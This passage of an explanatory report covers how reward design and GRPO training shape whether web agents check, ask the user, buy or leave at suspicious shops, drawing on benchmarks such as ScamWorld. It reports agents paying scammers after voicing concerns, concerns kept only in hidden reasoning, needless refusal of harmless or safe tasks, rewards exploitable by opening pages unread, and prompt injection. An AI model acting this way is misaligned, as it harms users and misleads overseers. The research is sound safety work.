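# Rewarding web agents for checking claims and asking the user instead of refusing

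## What can a web agent do when a page looks suspicious, and how do rewards shape its choice?

A web agent is a language model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user by clicking, typing and navigating. People use these agents to shop, book travel and fill in forms, so the agents run into the same fake stores, hidden fees and false claims that people do. Developers can shape how an agent responds with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The scoring largely determines whether the agent learns to investigate a suspicious page, ask the user or leave.

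Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a discounted television on a wheeled stand. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a real search of this kind. The top sponsored result on Google offered the television for 124.25 Australian dollars. The link redirected to a throwaway .shop address, where a store using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI displayed trust seals with no issuer and counters suggesting that stock was running out. Suppose also that the checkout requires a delivery fee, payable by transfer to a private person, as on other scam sites that Wu and colleagues collected.

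The agent can proceed and pay. Paying is a commit action, a step that is hard to undo, like submitting a password or granting access to an account.

Before committing, the agent can take a verification step, which is any action that helps it find out whether a claim on the page is true, such as opening the store's terms, finding the chain's own website or searching for the product. In the ALDI case, one search would have helped a lot, because Google's automatic summary stated that ALDI does not currently sell a television on wheels.

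The agent can ask the user, which this report calls escalation. It pauses, reports that the fee goes to a private individual, and waits for a decision. Browser agents used to pause like this by default. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) describes an agent that no longer needs approval for every action. When a detector flags a page's content, the agent receives a warning to check with the user if needed, so whether to ask is now partly the agent's decision.

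The agent can change the order. If the store were genuine but the basket contained a warranty nobody requested, the agent could remove the warranty and buy the television.

Or it can abandon the purchase, ending the task without the commit action and telling the user why.

An agent that closes the tab as soon as it sees the .shop address also spends nothing, so a score that counts only lost money cannot distinguish it from an agent that leaves after reading the payment terms. But many honest small shops have odd addresses, and an agent that leaves because of the address will leave those too. Taken to the extreme, this becomes blanket refusal, where the agent declines legitimate and fraudulent tasks alike. An agent that leaves because the fee goes to a private person will stay at a shop where it doesn't. Evidence-backed abandonment also gives the user a specific reason that they can examine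 or overrule.

Both kinds of stop are common. In 1,700 test runs on rebuilt scam sites, agents avoided the commit action and warned the user, and in 817 of those runs they stopped before any of the decisive evidence was on screen. Some of these early stops may still have been based on real warning signs, such as a famous brand appearing at a web address it doesn't own. The same agents completed nearly every task on honest sites, so the early stops don't indicate blanket refusal. Wu and colleagues also describe an agent that checked before stopping. While trying to buy an online course, it read the fine print, opened the terms mentioned there, found a subscription of 29 dollars a month, and stopped before paying with the saved card.

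The right response also depends on the kind of hazard. Fraud aimed at humans, like the fake ALDI store, deceives the buyer about who is selling or what will arrive. Dark patterns are interface designs that steer the buyer towards choices that benefit the site's owner. *DECEPTICON* (2025) lists fees that appear only at checkout and add-ons that the buyer must deselect, and *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) gives the example of a shop that slips services into the cart. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a page to make an AI agent act against its user's wishes, for instance by forwarding private emails.

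An agent that notices a dark pattern can often work around it and finish the purchase. *DECEPTICON* is designed so that a way around always exists. An agent can also ignore a hidden instruction and continue with the user's task. But if the store is fake, the agent can't place the order safely.

### Policies, rollouts and rewards

*Scamlexity*, a 2025 test by the security company Guardio, shows the kind of variation in behavior that reinforcement learning works on. Guardio built a fake Walmart store and told Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch there. Over several runs, Comet sometimes refused, sometimes paused and asked the user to complete the checkout, and sometimes filled in the saved address and card details and paid. Guardio reported no counts, so the test gives little evidence of how often each outcome occurs.

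Endings vary like this because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as a situation and the next token as an action. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation. For a web agent, the text so far includes the user's request and the pages it has visited, and a short run of tokens makes up a click or a message. At the fake checkout, a policy might pay six times in ten, refuse three times and open the terms page once, and training changes these probabilities.

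A rollout is one complete attempt at the task during training, from the request to the agent's last message. A grader then assigns the rollout a number, called the reward. The grader may be a program that checks the shop's event log to see whether a payment went through, a second language model that reads the transcript, or a person. Anthropic described one such reward in November 2025. During training, its model encounters malicious instructions in simulated web content and earns a reward when it identifies them and refuses to comply.

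An outcome reward scores only the end result, such as 1 if the agent kept the user's money from the fraudster and 0 if it did not. A process reward scores individual steps, such as opening the terms page, and the rollout's total is the sum over its steps. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can verify the result, but they don't show which step caused the success or failure. Process rewards give denser feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if the designer specifies them badly. For example, an agent could earn points for opening terms pages while ignoring their contents.

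Training an agent to ask questions requires someone to answer them. There are far too many rollouts for a person to do this, so developers use a user simulator, usually another language model that plays the user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes simulated users that range from cooperative ones with a clear task to vague and emotional ones. The choice of simulator affects what the agent learns. *MIMESIS* (2026) found that off-the-shelf language models can substantially distort how difficult the interaction is. Agents trained with its purpose-built simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, under all nine simulated users held out for testing. Those results concern dialogue. For a shopping agent, the worry would be a simulated user who always replies at once and always knows the answer, because the agent would not learn that a question can delay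 the task or go unanswered.

### One update with GRPO

A reward of four points might be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so the training method needs an expected score for comparison. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second model of comparable size to predict that score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for mathematics problems, an alternative that needs fewer computing resources and is now widely used. GRPO runs the same task several times and uses the average reward as the expected score.

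Here is a group of four rollouts at the fake television store, with invented rewards that average 5.

| Rollout | What the agent does | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pays the private person | 0 | −5 |
| B | Refuses on arrival | 4 | −1 |
| C | Asks the user about the fee | 6 | +1 |
| D | Reads the terms, abandons the purchase and gives the reason | 10 | +5 |

The last column is the advantage, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains as how much better an action is than the average in that situation. The update adjusts the model's internal weights so that the text the agent produced in C and D becomes more probable and the text in A and B less probable, with A and D pulling hardest. The original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

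$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

The standard deviation here is about 3.6, so dividing by it shrinks the advantages to roughly −1.39, −0.28, +0.28 and +1.39 without changing their order or signs. Some researchers leave the division out, as in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The method also limits how much credit the update can gain from changing any token's probability, and penalises the policy for drifting far from a reference copy of the model.

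Rollout B refuses and earns four points, but the update discourages it because the group's average reward is higher. If D were replaced with a second rollout that pays the private person, the rewards would be 0, 4, 6 and 0, and the average would fall to 2.5. B would then have an advantage of +1.5, so the update would encourage the same refusal even though its reward hasn't changed.

GRPO with an outcome reward also gives every step in a rollout the same advantage, as *My FAULT* (2026) points out. If the agent in D clicked on a pointless banner before it opened the terms, that click becomes more probable too. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version with process rewards, in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps from that point on, so a late mistake and an early success can get different scores. When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the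 advantages are zero and the outcomes contribute nothing to the update, whether the agent paid the fraudster in all four rollouts or walked away in all four.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) includes a group of four rollouts from the training of an agent that calls software tools. The task involved files rather than web pages. The user had asked for a summary of recent research on sound-wave therapy. A language model graded the rollouts by comparing them in pairs, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The rollout that found a research file and summarised it scored 2.5, the one that refused the request scored 2, and two that answered from general knowledge scored 1 and 0.5. The refusal scored above the average of 1.5, so the update encourages it, leaving aside separate reward terms for format and length, even though the request was harmless.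 Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's ranking was more conservative than their instructions. GRPO cannot correct such a mistake because it relies only on the grader's scores to determine which rollout was better.

The method also works only if the agent sometimes shows the useful behaviour in its attempts. Rollout D could pull the policy towards reading the terms only because the agent happened to read them in one of its four attempts. If a policy opens the terms page in one attempt in a hundred, about 4% of groups of four will include such an attempt, compared with about 47% of groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that training on a model's own rollouts has "little to reinforce" when the desirable behaviour rarely appears in them.

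*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) shows this in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers trained two small models with the same reinforcement learning. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already tended to verify its intermediate results and back out of failing approaches, reached about 60% accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B showed little of either habit and reached about 30%. When the researchers first trained Llama on worked examples showing these habits, it caught up, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

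That experiment used PPO and number puzzles, so it is indirect evidence about shopping agents. The constraint should still apply to them, because it comes from training an agent on its own attempts. An agent that never opens a terms page during training will never receive the reward for opening one, however large that reward is. Developers have to show it examples first, or design the training tasks so that it sometimes opens one by chance.

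## Do agents check, ask or stop without being trained to?

Current agents often stop when a page looks like a scam. They rarely investigate first, and more limited evidence suggests that they ask the user too little. These agents run on commercial models that their developers have probably already trained to be somewhat cautious, as Anthropic did by rewarding refusals of injected instructions. The results below therefore show how agents behave without further training for suspicious shops and forms.

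### How ScamWorld tests an agent

Scam sites are short-lived, and an agent tested on a live one could send real money to a fraudster. Wu and colleagues therefore rebuilt 363 reported scam sites as working local copies. These cover 26 languages and include fake shops, rental listings, investment platforms and job offers. The team also built 53 legitimate sites the same way. In each run, the agent starts on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental.

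Fraud often becomes visible only after the payment, when the goods don't arrive. To give the agent something it can detect, every rebuilt scam site shows a "key red flag", a sign of the underlying fraud, before the agent can reach the commit action. On the rental site, for example, users must send a deposit of 150 dollars to a private owner through the payment service Zelle, and the page states that the deposit doesn't count towards the rental. About half of the original sites already contained the red flag, at least in part. The researchers added it to the rest, following the documented method of the fraud. Real scam sites may show an agent fewer signs of fraud.

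The agent is counted as deceived if the website's event log shows a commit action, even if it warned the user afterwards. A run counts as a correct stop if the agent held back and its final message warned of fraud. A language model checks the message for that warning, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 111. All other runs count as failures.

Six models made one attempt at each of 377 tasks on the scam sites, 2,262 runs in all. They fell for the scam in 492 runs and stopped correctly in 1,700. The last column below comes from a separate test, in which the researchers asked each model directly whether the site was legitimate or a scam.

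| Model | Deceived on scam sites | Stopped and warned | Completed on legitimate sites | Recognised scam when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% | 98% |

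Of the 363 sites, 186 deceived none of the six models and 13 deceived all six. The most deceptive sites looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment.

All six models ran in one scaffold, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its clicks. Commercial browser agents add their own warnings and pauses, so their rates could differ. The six also don't include the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

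### Noticing the problem and paying anyway

When Wu and colleagues asked models directly whether sites were scams, the models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. They mislabelled at most 9% of legitimate sites as scams. The share of scams a model recognised did little to predict how often it was deceived. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98% of scams but fell for 35% of them, while Claude Haiku 5.5 recognised the fewest and was among the least deceived.

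A direct question can itself suggest a scam to the model, so the 97% doesn't prove that the agents had noticed anything while shopping. The figure also overstates how well the models understood the scams. On a sample of 80 sites, they pointed to signs such as fake reviews and seals on nearly every site, but identified how the fraud takes the money on only a third to a half of them.

The runs are better evidence. In 220 of the 492 deceptions (45%), the agent mentioned a specific risk on the site and then went ahead. The agent on the rental site questioned the deposit to a private owner, then paid it. Another agent, trying to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus, noted that the site required a 200-rouble payment first and paid it. In 164 of the 220 runs, the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning, so anyone monitoring only its responses would have missed it. In many of the other 272 deceptions,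 the agent may simply not have noticed a risk.

The same gap appears outside fraud. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks in which two harmless facts on different screens together reveal a danger to a third person, such as booking a hot-tub session for a client whose record says she is pregnant and should avoid hot water. When shown the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed, several models with reasoning switched on answered "stop" on 90% to 97% of the dangerous tasks and 9% to 15% of near-identical safe ones. When they had to act on the same pages, they made 18% to 51% of the dangerous bookings, including an MRI scan that one agent confirmed after writing that it was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker.

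### The user's request as permission

Agents most often justified going ahead by saying that the user had asked for it. Wu and colleagues found this explanation in 317 of 354 deceptions where the agent had voiced a concern. Some agents treated a spending limit as approval for an unexpected fee or a private payee, although a user who allows 200 dollars for a rental has only set a maximum price. Agents that stopped tended to read the request more narrowly, and in 1,230 of the 1,700 correct stops they said the request didn't authorise the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models reported the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

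An agent's stated reason may not be what drove its choice, and one result suggests that permission doesn't fully explain why agents went ahead. After raising a concern, agents still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment runs, but in only 3 of 360 runs that involved credentials, card details or wallet access. When the user's instruction supplied a password or recovery phrase, no agent submitted it. If agents treated every request as permission, they should have treated these requests like the payment requests. Earlier training may have taught these models to guard passwords much more closely than money, though the experiment can't confirm that.

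Agents also overstep when they work from a written description instead of a website. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave sixteen models shopping scenarios in which the evidence about a product was sometimes missing or contradictory. Models committed to purchases even when their own answer recorded the evidence as missing. Fifteen people who judged such scenarios from the buyer's position most often chose "confirm first". The instructions encouraged buying by telling the models that the user didn't want unnecessary interruptions and that a recommendation alone left the task unfinished. But users do give instructions like that, and an agent has to work out what they don't specify.

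### How rarely agents check

In the 492 runs where agents fell for the scam, they took a median of two more actions before committing once the key red flag came into view. Only 13 of those runs included a visit to an about, terms, reviews or contact page.

Agents that stopped correctly hardly investigated either. Nearly half of their stops came before the decisive evidence was on screen. In 927 of the 1,700, the agent didn't navigate at all, and it opened one of those four kinds of page in only 88. The agent that found the hidden $29 subscription in a course's terms was therefore unusual.

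Most early stops still had some basis. Almost every warning cited something on the page, and the models stopped correctly on 58% to 80% of tasks even under a stricter count that requires the agent to name a specific sign of fraud. However, certain fake trust signals appear only on the benchmark's scam sites, so an agent could score well by treating many seals and glowing reviews as proof of fraud. In the real world, that agent would wrongly reject some honest shops. When Wu and colleagues removed the fake signals, correct stops fell by 5 points, but this difference is too uncertain to show whether the models relied on those signals.

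In the main test, the agents couldn't reach a search engine and could inspect only the site's own pages. A follow-up explicitly allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to use a search engine and a few services for verifying websites, but neither model used them in 100 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a small test of two models can't establish that agents never look things up.

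Across the correct stops and deceptions together, about one run in twenty included a visit to a terms page or something similar. If such visits were spread evenly, only about one in six GRPO groups of four rollouts would contain one, and a reward for checking would find no checks to reward in the other groups. The number of useful checks may be lower still, because an agent can open a page without using what is on it.

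Some models look beyond what the task requires. In one version of their office tasks, Zhou and colleagues put the crucial fact about the person in an email that the agent didn't need to open. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash opened it in none of its runs without reasoning and in 6% with reasoning. Another build of the same model, with reasoning, opened it in 48%. That build made the harmful booking in 14% of the runs where it had read the email and in 88% of those where it hadn't. The comparison isn't controlled, since an agent that reads extra emails may be more careful in other ways, but the email did contain the fact the agent needed.

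### What a one-sentence warning changes

Wu and colleagues reran the tasks on three models after adding one sentence to each user's instruction, with a warning that a site might be a scam and a request to check before paying or giving out details. The deception rate fell from about 25% to about 1% overall, and from 34% to 2% on payment tasks. Completion on the legitimate sites dropped by 3 points because the agents now failed 5 of 159 tasks, 4 of them with Qwen3.8 Flash.

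That is a large effect for one sentence, and it raises the question of whether training is worthwhile. But the sentence tells agents to check, and the reported results cover how the runs ended, not how many pages the agents opened, so some agents may have stopped without checking. In the one warned run shown in detail, the agent stopped at its first step on an investment site promising a return of 8,000%. It had good reason to stop there, but an agent that stops so readily might also stop on a real shop with an odd address and a clumsy checkout. The 53 legitimate sites are a small sample for judging how often that would happen.

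The warning also came from the user. Telling the same three models that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference, because 77 deceptions became correct stops but 61 correct stops became deceptions. Zhou and colleagues tested the source of a warning more directly by placing one sentence describing the danger either in the user's instruction or in an email that the agent read on screen. Across four model configurations, agents went ahead with the harmful booking in 1% to 17% of runs when the user gave the warning, and in 7% to 58% when it was in the email. A general instruction to look for anything unsafe on the screen helped less than a specific warning. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, the general instruction cut harmful bookings from 50% to 28%, while the specific warning from the user cut them to about 2%. But a shopper who already knows what is wrong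 with a site probably doesn't need the agent to spot it.

### Personal data and dark patterns

Agents in ScamWorld were far more careful with credentials than with money, going ahead in only 2% of the tasks that asked for credentials, card details or wallet access. In an earlier study, *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) gave four models a user profile with a social security number, payment card and password, and sent them to 91 fake sites built for the test. Without privacy guidance, the models handed over critical data in 54% to 93% of sessions. The study used older models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and different sites, so newer training or the design of the test could explain the gap.

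The title comes from a session in which Llama 4 Scout voiced suspicion after submitting the card details. The prompt with the strongest guidance told agents to pause before submitting anything and consider whether the site was safe. With that prompt, agents that had called the site suspicious still submitted critical data in 35.9% of sessions, compared with 66.1% for agents that voiced no suspicion. Agents that voiced suspicion therefore submitted data much less often, but still far too often to protect the user. Roy and colleagues also report no leaks on ten honest sites, but this result is hard to interpret because they count a leak when the data reaches an attacker, and an honest site presumably has no attacker.

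ScamWorld has no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would have done better on the same sites. *DECEPTICON* compares people with agents, but on dark patterns rather than fraud. It recruited 200 people and gave them the same instructions as the agents, without mentioning dark patterns. The manipulation worked on people in 31% of the generated tasks and on agents in 60% to 79%. On archived copies of real sites, the figures were 33% for people and 55% to 71% for agents. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

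People had little advantage over agents against sneaking, which includes hidden fees and preselected add-ons. It worked on people 55% of the time, slightly more often than on the most resistant agent. The gap was widest for social proof, such as claims that many others are buying an item, which worked on 18% of people and on at least 60% of agents.

Warnings also helped less here than in ScamWorld. Adding definitions and examples of dark patterns to the instructions lowered the rate for GPT-5 only from 71% to 60%. This may be partly because an agent can avoid a fake store by stopping, but to avoid a dark pattern it must find the box to untick and then continue. Some agents recognized the trick. One called a pop-up for a vinyl cutter a classic pressured sales tactic, but clicked its button because the deal might save money.

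### How often agents ask

ScamWorld can't measure how often agents ask the user questions. An agent can only reach the user by sending a message that ends the run, so a question that includes a warning counts as a correct stop, and one without a warning counts as a failure. Only 70 runs ended in failure, mostly because of the agents' own limitations, so questions without a warning must have been rare.

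The evidence on agents that can ask and carry on comes from ordinary tasks without fraud. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), nine models could put up to five questions per run to a simulated user, whose request often left out details. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, so most runs contained none. Only 24% of the questions concerned a requirement that the user had omitted. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question wasn't enough to recover the tasks it lost to vague requests, so the agent also has to know what to ask about. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tested agents on phones, found that by default they sought at most 44.3% of the information that only the user could supply.

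Agents ask more often when they notice a danger. In the office tasks of Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stopped and asked in 15% of the dangerous runs without reasoning and 32% with it, and the other build did so in 52%. With reasoning, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still made the harmful booking in about half of its runs, usually after writing down the conflict. Recognising a danger is evidently not enough to make an agent check it or ask about it.

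Stronger models may simply be more cautious. Five configurations of Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs, but also left much of the harmless work undone. Claude Opus 5.5 made no harmful bookings, but stopped before finishing 21% of the safe versions of the same tasks.

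## When is checking or asking worth more than buying or walking away?

A web agent at a suspicious shop usually can't be sure whether the shop is honest. Decision theory compares the agent's choices by their expected value, which is the sum of what each possible outcome is worth multiplied by its probability. The best choice depends on how likely fraud is, how much a mistake costs, and how much the agent can find out before it pays.

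### Buying or leaving

Suppose an agent can only buy or leave. It scores +1 for buying from an honest shop, −λ for paying a scammer and 0 for leaving, where λ (lambda) is the harm of a scam divided by the benefit of a good purchase. If the television from the fake ALDI store would save the user about 14 dollars compared with another shop, and a scammer would keep the full price of about 124 dollars, the loss is about nine times the gain, so λ is about 9.

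If p is the probability that the shop is honest, the expected value of buying is

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda$$

Leaving is worth 0, so the agent should buy only if this number is positive, which means

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 9, the agent should buy only if it is more than 90% sure that the shop is honest. With λ = 1, anything above 50% is enough.

This is Chow's rule, which comes from C. K. Chow's work on machines that recognise characters. Such a machine can name an unclear character or reject it and leave it for someone else. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting and how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated the rule as rejecting whenever the probability of the most likely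 answer is below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, apply the rule to language models that answer questions, with the same three payoffs as above. They also prove that training a model on these payoffs can drive it towards refusing everything, although a rational agent with the same payoffs would not.

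The agent doesn't need a precise probability to follow the rule. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it only matters whether the probability is above or below the threshold. At λ = 9, the agent should buy whether it is 93% or 98% sure.

### What a check is worth

An agent that is 80% sure a shop is honest should leave under Chow's rule with λ = 9. But the user then loses every purchase from the four in five such shops that are honest. A verification step might help the agent identify those shops.

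Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* showed how to put a price on information. Howard imagined a company bidding for a building contract and asked how much it should pay to learn the lowest rival bid. That amount, called the value of information, is what the company would earn on average if it learned the bid before deciding, minus what it would earn on average if it decided without knowing the bid.

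Information is worth nothing if it couldn't change the decision. The University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, an engineering course on decisions, adds two limits. Information is never worth less than zero before its price is subtracted, because the decision maker can ignore it. It is also never worth more than perfect information, which removes all uncertainty.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose λ is 9 and the agent has seen enough odd signs to put the chance of a scam at 20%. It can run a check, which subtracts 0.1 points for time and effort. The check flags 90% of scams, but also 5% of honest shops.

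Out of 100 shops like this one, 80 are honest and 20 are scams. An agent that buys from all of them gains 80 points and loses 180, an average of −1.0 per shop, while an agent that walks away from all of them averages 0.

If the agent checks first, the checks flag 18 of the scams and 4 of the honest shops, and the agent leaves those 22. It buys from the remaining 78, of which 76 are honest and 2 are scams. It gains 76 points from the honest shops and loses 18 on the 2 scams, for a total of 58. Subtracting 10 points for the 100 checks leaves 48, so checking first is worth 0.48 points per shop.

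The value of the information is 0.58 per shop, well above the 0.1 deducted for checking. A perfect check would be worth 0.8, because the agent would buy from all 80 honest shops and none of the scams.

If the chance of a scam is s, buying is worth 1 − 10s, checking first is worth 0.85 − 1.85s, and leaving is worth 0. Checking is therefore the best choice when s is between about 1.8% and 46%. The agent should buy if s is lower and leave if it is higher.

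At the extremes, the result of the check can't change the decision. If the chance of a scam is below about 0.6%, a flagged shop is still more than 90% likely to be honest, so the agent would buy anyway. If the chance is above about 51%, even a shop that passes the check is too risky to buy from. Between these extremes and the range where checking is best, the check could change the decision, but not often enough to justify checking. Checking is worth most when the chance of a scam is 10%, because buying and leaving are then equally good.

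The check must also catch at least 63% of scams to be worth more than leaving, assuming the same false alarms, price and 20% chance of fraud. This requirement matters for web agents because the scammer writes most of what the agent can read on the site. Reading a fake store's glowing reviews takes time and catches almost no scams. Looking up the real chain's website uses a source the scammer doesn't control.

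The same reasoning applies to repeated checks. After one clean result, the chance of a scam falls from 20% to about 2.6%. This is still above 1.8%, so a second check of the same quality would be worthwhile, raising the average from 0.48 to about 0.53, but a third would not. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. If the same fraudster wrote the terms page and the reviews, a scam that passes one check will probably pass the other, so the second check adds little.

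### Deciding now or later

A purchase takes many steps, and the agent can stop at any of them. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study when a model should give up on a mathematics problem. Under their rule, it gives up as soon as the expected value of continuing falls below the reward for giving up, which the developer sets. The model Phi-3 normally solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When it gave up on 90% of them under this rule, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the user minds the unanswered 90%.

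Waiting can be valuable because later steps bring more evidence. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) shows this for a small model that can hand a task to a larger one partway through. In a simulation, one version of the small model chose at each step between finishing alone and handing over immediately. It handed over 68% of tasks, and 93.4% ended with a correct answer. Another version also accounted for what one more step might reveal. It handed over 40%, and 96.0% ended correctly, at a lower average cost. The simulation was designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so it illustrates the theory but provides little evidence about real agents.

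The value of waiting is a reason for a shopping agent to browse further before deciding. Putting the television in the basket carries almost no risk and can reveal a delivery fee payable to a private person. An agent that leaves at the home page misses that evidence. However, some steps before payment are risky, because a fake store that has the user's address and phone number can misuse them even if the agent never pays.

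### When asking is better

A question to the user can be valued in the same way. Suppose that asking costs 0.3 points because it interrupts the user, who approves 98% of honest shops but also 20% of scams. At a 20% chance of fraud, asking is worth

$$0.8 \times 0.98 - 9 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 - 0.3 \approx 0.12$$

Asking is better than buying or leaving, but worse than checking. Even if the question had no penalty, asking would yield only 0.42, because the user in this example lets through twice as many scams as the check does.

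| Chance of a scam | Buy | Leave | Check first | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 60% | −5.00 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.99 |

The result depends heavily on the user's reliability. Shaikh's formula makes this explicit. A model should hand over when its own chance of being right is below

$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

where q is the chance that the helper is right, γ is the cost of asking and L is the cost of an error. An unreliable helper lowers the threshold, so the agent should ask less often. Shaikh's helper is a larger model, but the point carries over to a user who can't recognise a fake store. An agent that passes along the evidence it has found could make its user more reliable, which would raise the value of asking.

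Asking is worth more than buying or walking away when only the user knows the answer. Suppose an honest shop adds a surcharge for faster delivery, and users accept such a charge half the time. Paying it is worth +1 if the user wants it and −1 if not, so it averages 0. Declining the order is also worth 0. If the agent asks first, it gains 1 point half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.5, or 0.2 after a penalty of 0.3 for asking. Reading the shop's pages wouldn't help, because they don't contain the user's preference.

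Here too, asking is the best choice only when between 30% and 70% of users accept the surcharge. Above 70%, the agent does better by paying without asking, and below 30%, by declining. An agent that knows its user's habits can therefore ask less often.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a working method. The language model estimates how likely each possible user preference is, simulates answers to a few candidate questions, and calculates how much each answer would improve its final choice. It asks the best question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. One test used an online shop built for research. The researchers removed details from the shopping requests, so a request that named a brand and a size became "buy a t-shirt". The other tests covered guessing games, medical diagnosis and flight choices, and none of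 the tests involved fraud.

The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and question penalty, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each setting. Both exceptions came from a test that mixed animal guessing with diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the method scored 5.01 and the best alternative 3.65. At 0.10 it fell behind, with 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. In theory, an agent that calculates the value of information should never do worse than one that never asks. But the method relied on the model's own estimates of what it would learn, and overestimates would lead it to ask unnecessary questions despite a high penalty.

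### Who sets the costs?

The calculations above treat λ and the cost of a question as known, but in practice a developer has to choose them, sometimes without noticing. A common reward for training models to admit ignorance gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. A shopping agent with the same payoffs and no way to check would buy from the shop in the example, where one purchase in five goes to a scammer.

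The opposite mistake, setting λ too high, can produce an agent that refuses. If λ is 99, a shop must be at least 99% likely to be honest before the agent buys. A clean result from the check raises the probability only to about 97%, so the check can't change the decision, and the agent should leave without checking. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but because λ is too high, it refuses to buy from four honest shops for every scam it avoids.

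But when a good check is available, the developer doesn't need an exact value for λ. At a 20% chance of fraud, the check in the example beats both buying and leaving for any λ between about 0.8 and 33. A developer who doesn't know whether the harm from a scam is 5 or 20 times the benefit of a good purchase can still be confident that the agent should check. The exact value matters much more if the agent can only buy or leave.

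A payoff of 0 for leaving also assumes that a missed purchase costs the user nothing. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, drop that assumption for models that answer questions. If a wrong answer costs L and an unnecessary refusal costs C, the model should answer when its chance of being right is at least

$$\frac{L-C}{1+L}$$

With L = 9 and C = 2, the threshold for answering is 70% instead of 90%. This applies to questions that have an answer, where every refusal is unnecessary. A shopping agent is right to leave a scam, so it should lose C only when it leaves an honest shop. The threshold for buying then becomes λ/(1 + λ + C), which is 75% with λ = 9 and C = 2.

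The harm from a mistake also varies from case to case. A buyer can often recover a card payment, but often can't recover a transfer to a private person. Lei and colleagues scored each of their 15,000 questions by how much harm a failure would do. They showed language models four questions at a time, had them pick the ones where a failure would do the most and the least harm, and combined these choices into a scale. They checked the results against human ratings of a selection of questions. The method ranks harms well enough to compare them, but the researchers still had to decide how many points separate the top of the scale from the bottom.

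Under this scoring, more accurate models weren't always more useful. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but scored slightly lower overall because it refused fewer of the questions that had no proper answer. The most useful of the 20 models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, answered 62% correctly.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which varied the penalty for wrong answers in training on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions, treats λ as a value that developers should choose by trying several and measuring how often the model errs and how often it declines. A shopping agent would need the same kind of test on honest and fraudulent shops. The penalty for asking a question is harder to set. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, although the tenth of the day is probably more annoying than the first. They acknowledge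 that how much effort a question demands from a person is an open research problem.

### When the probabilities are wrong

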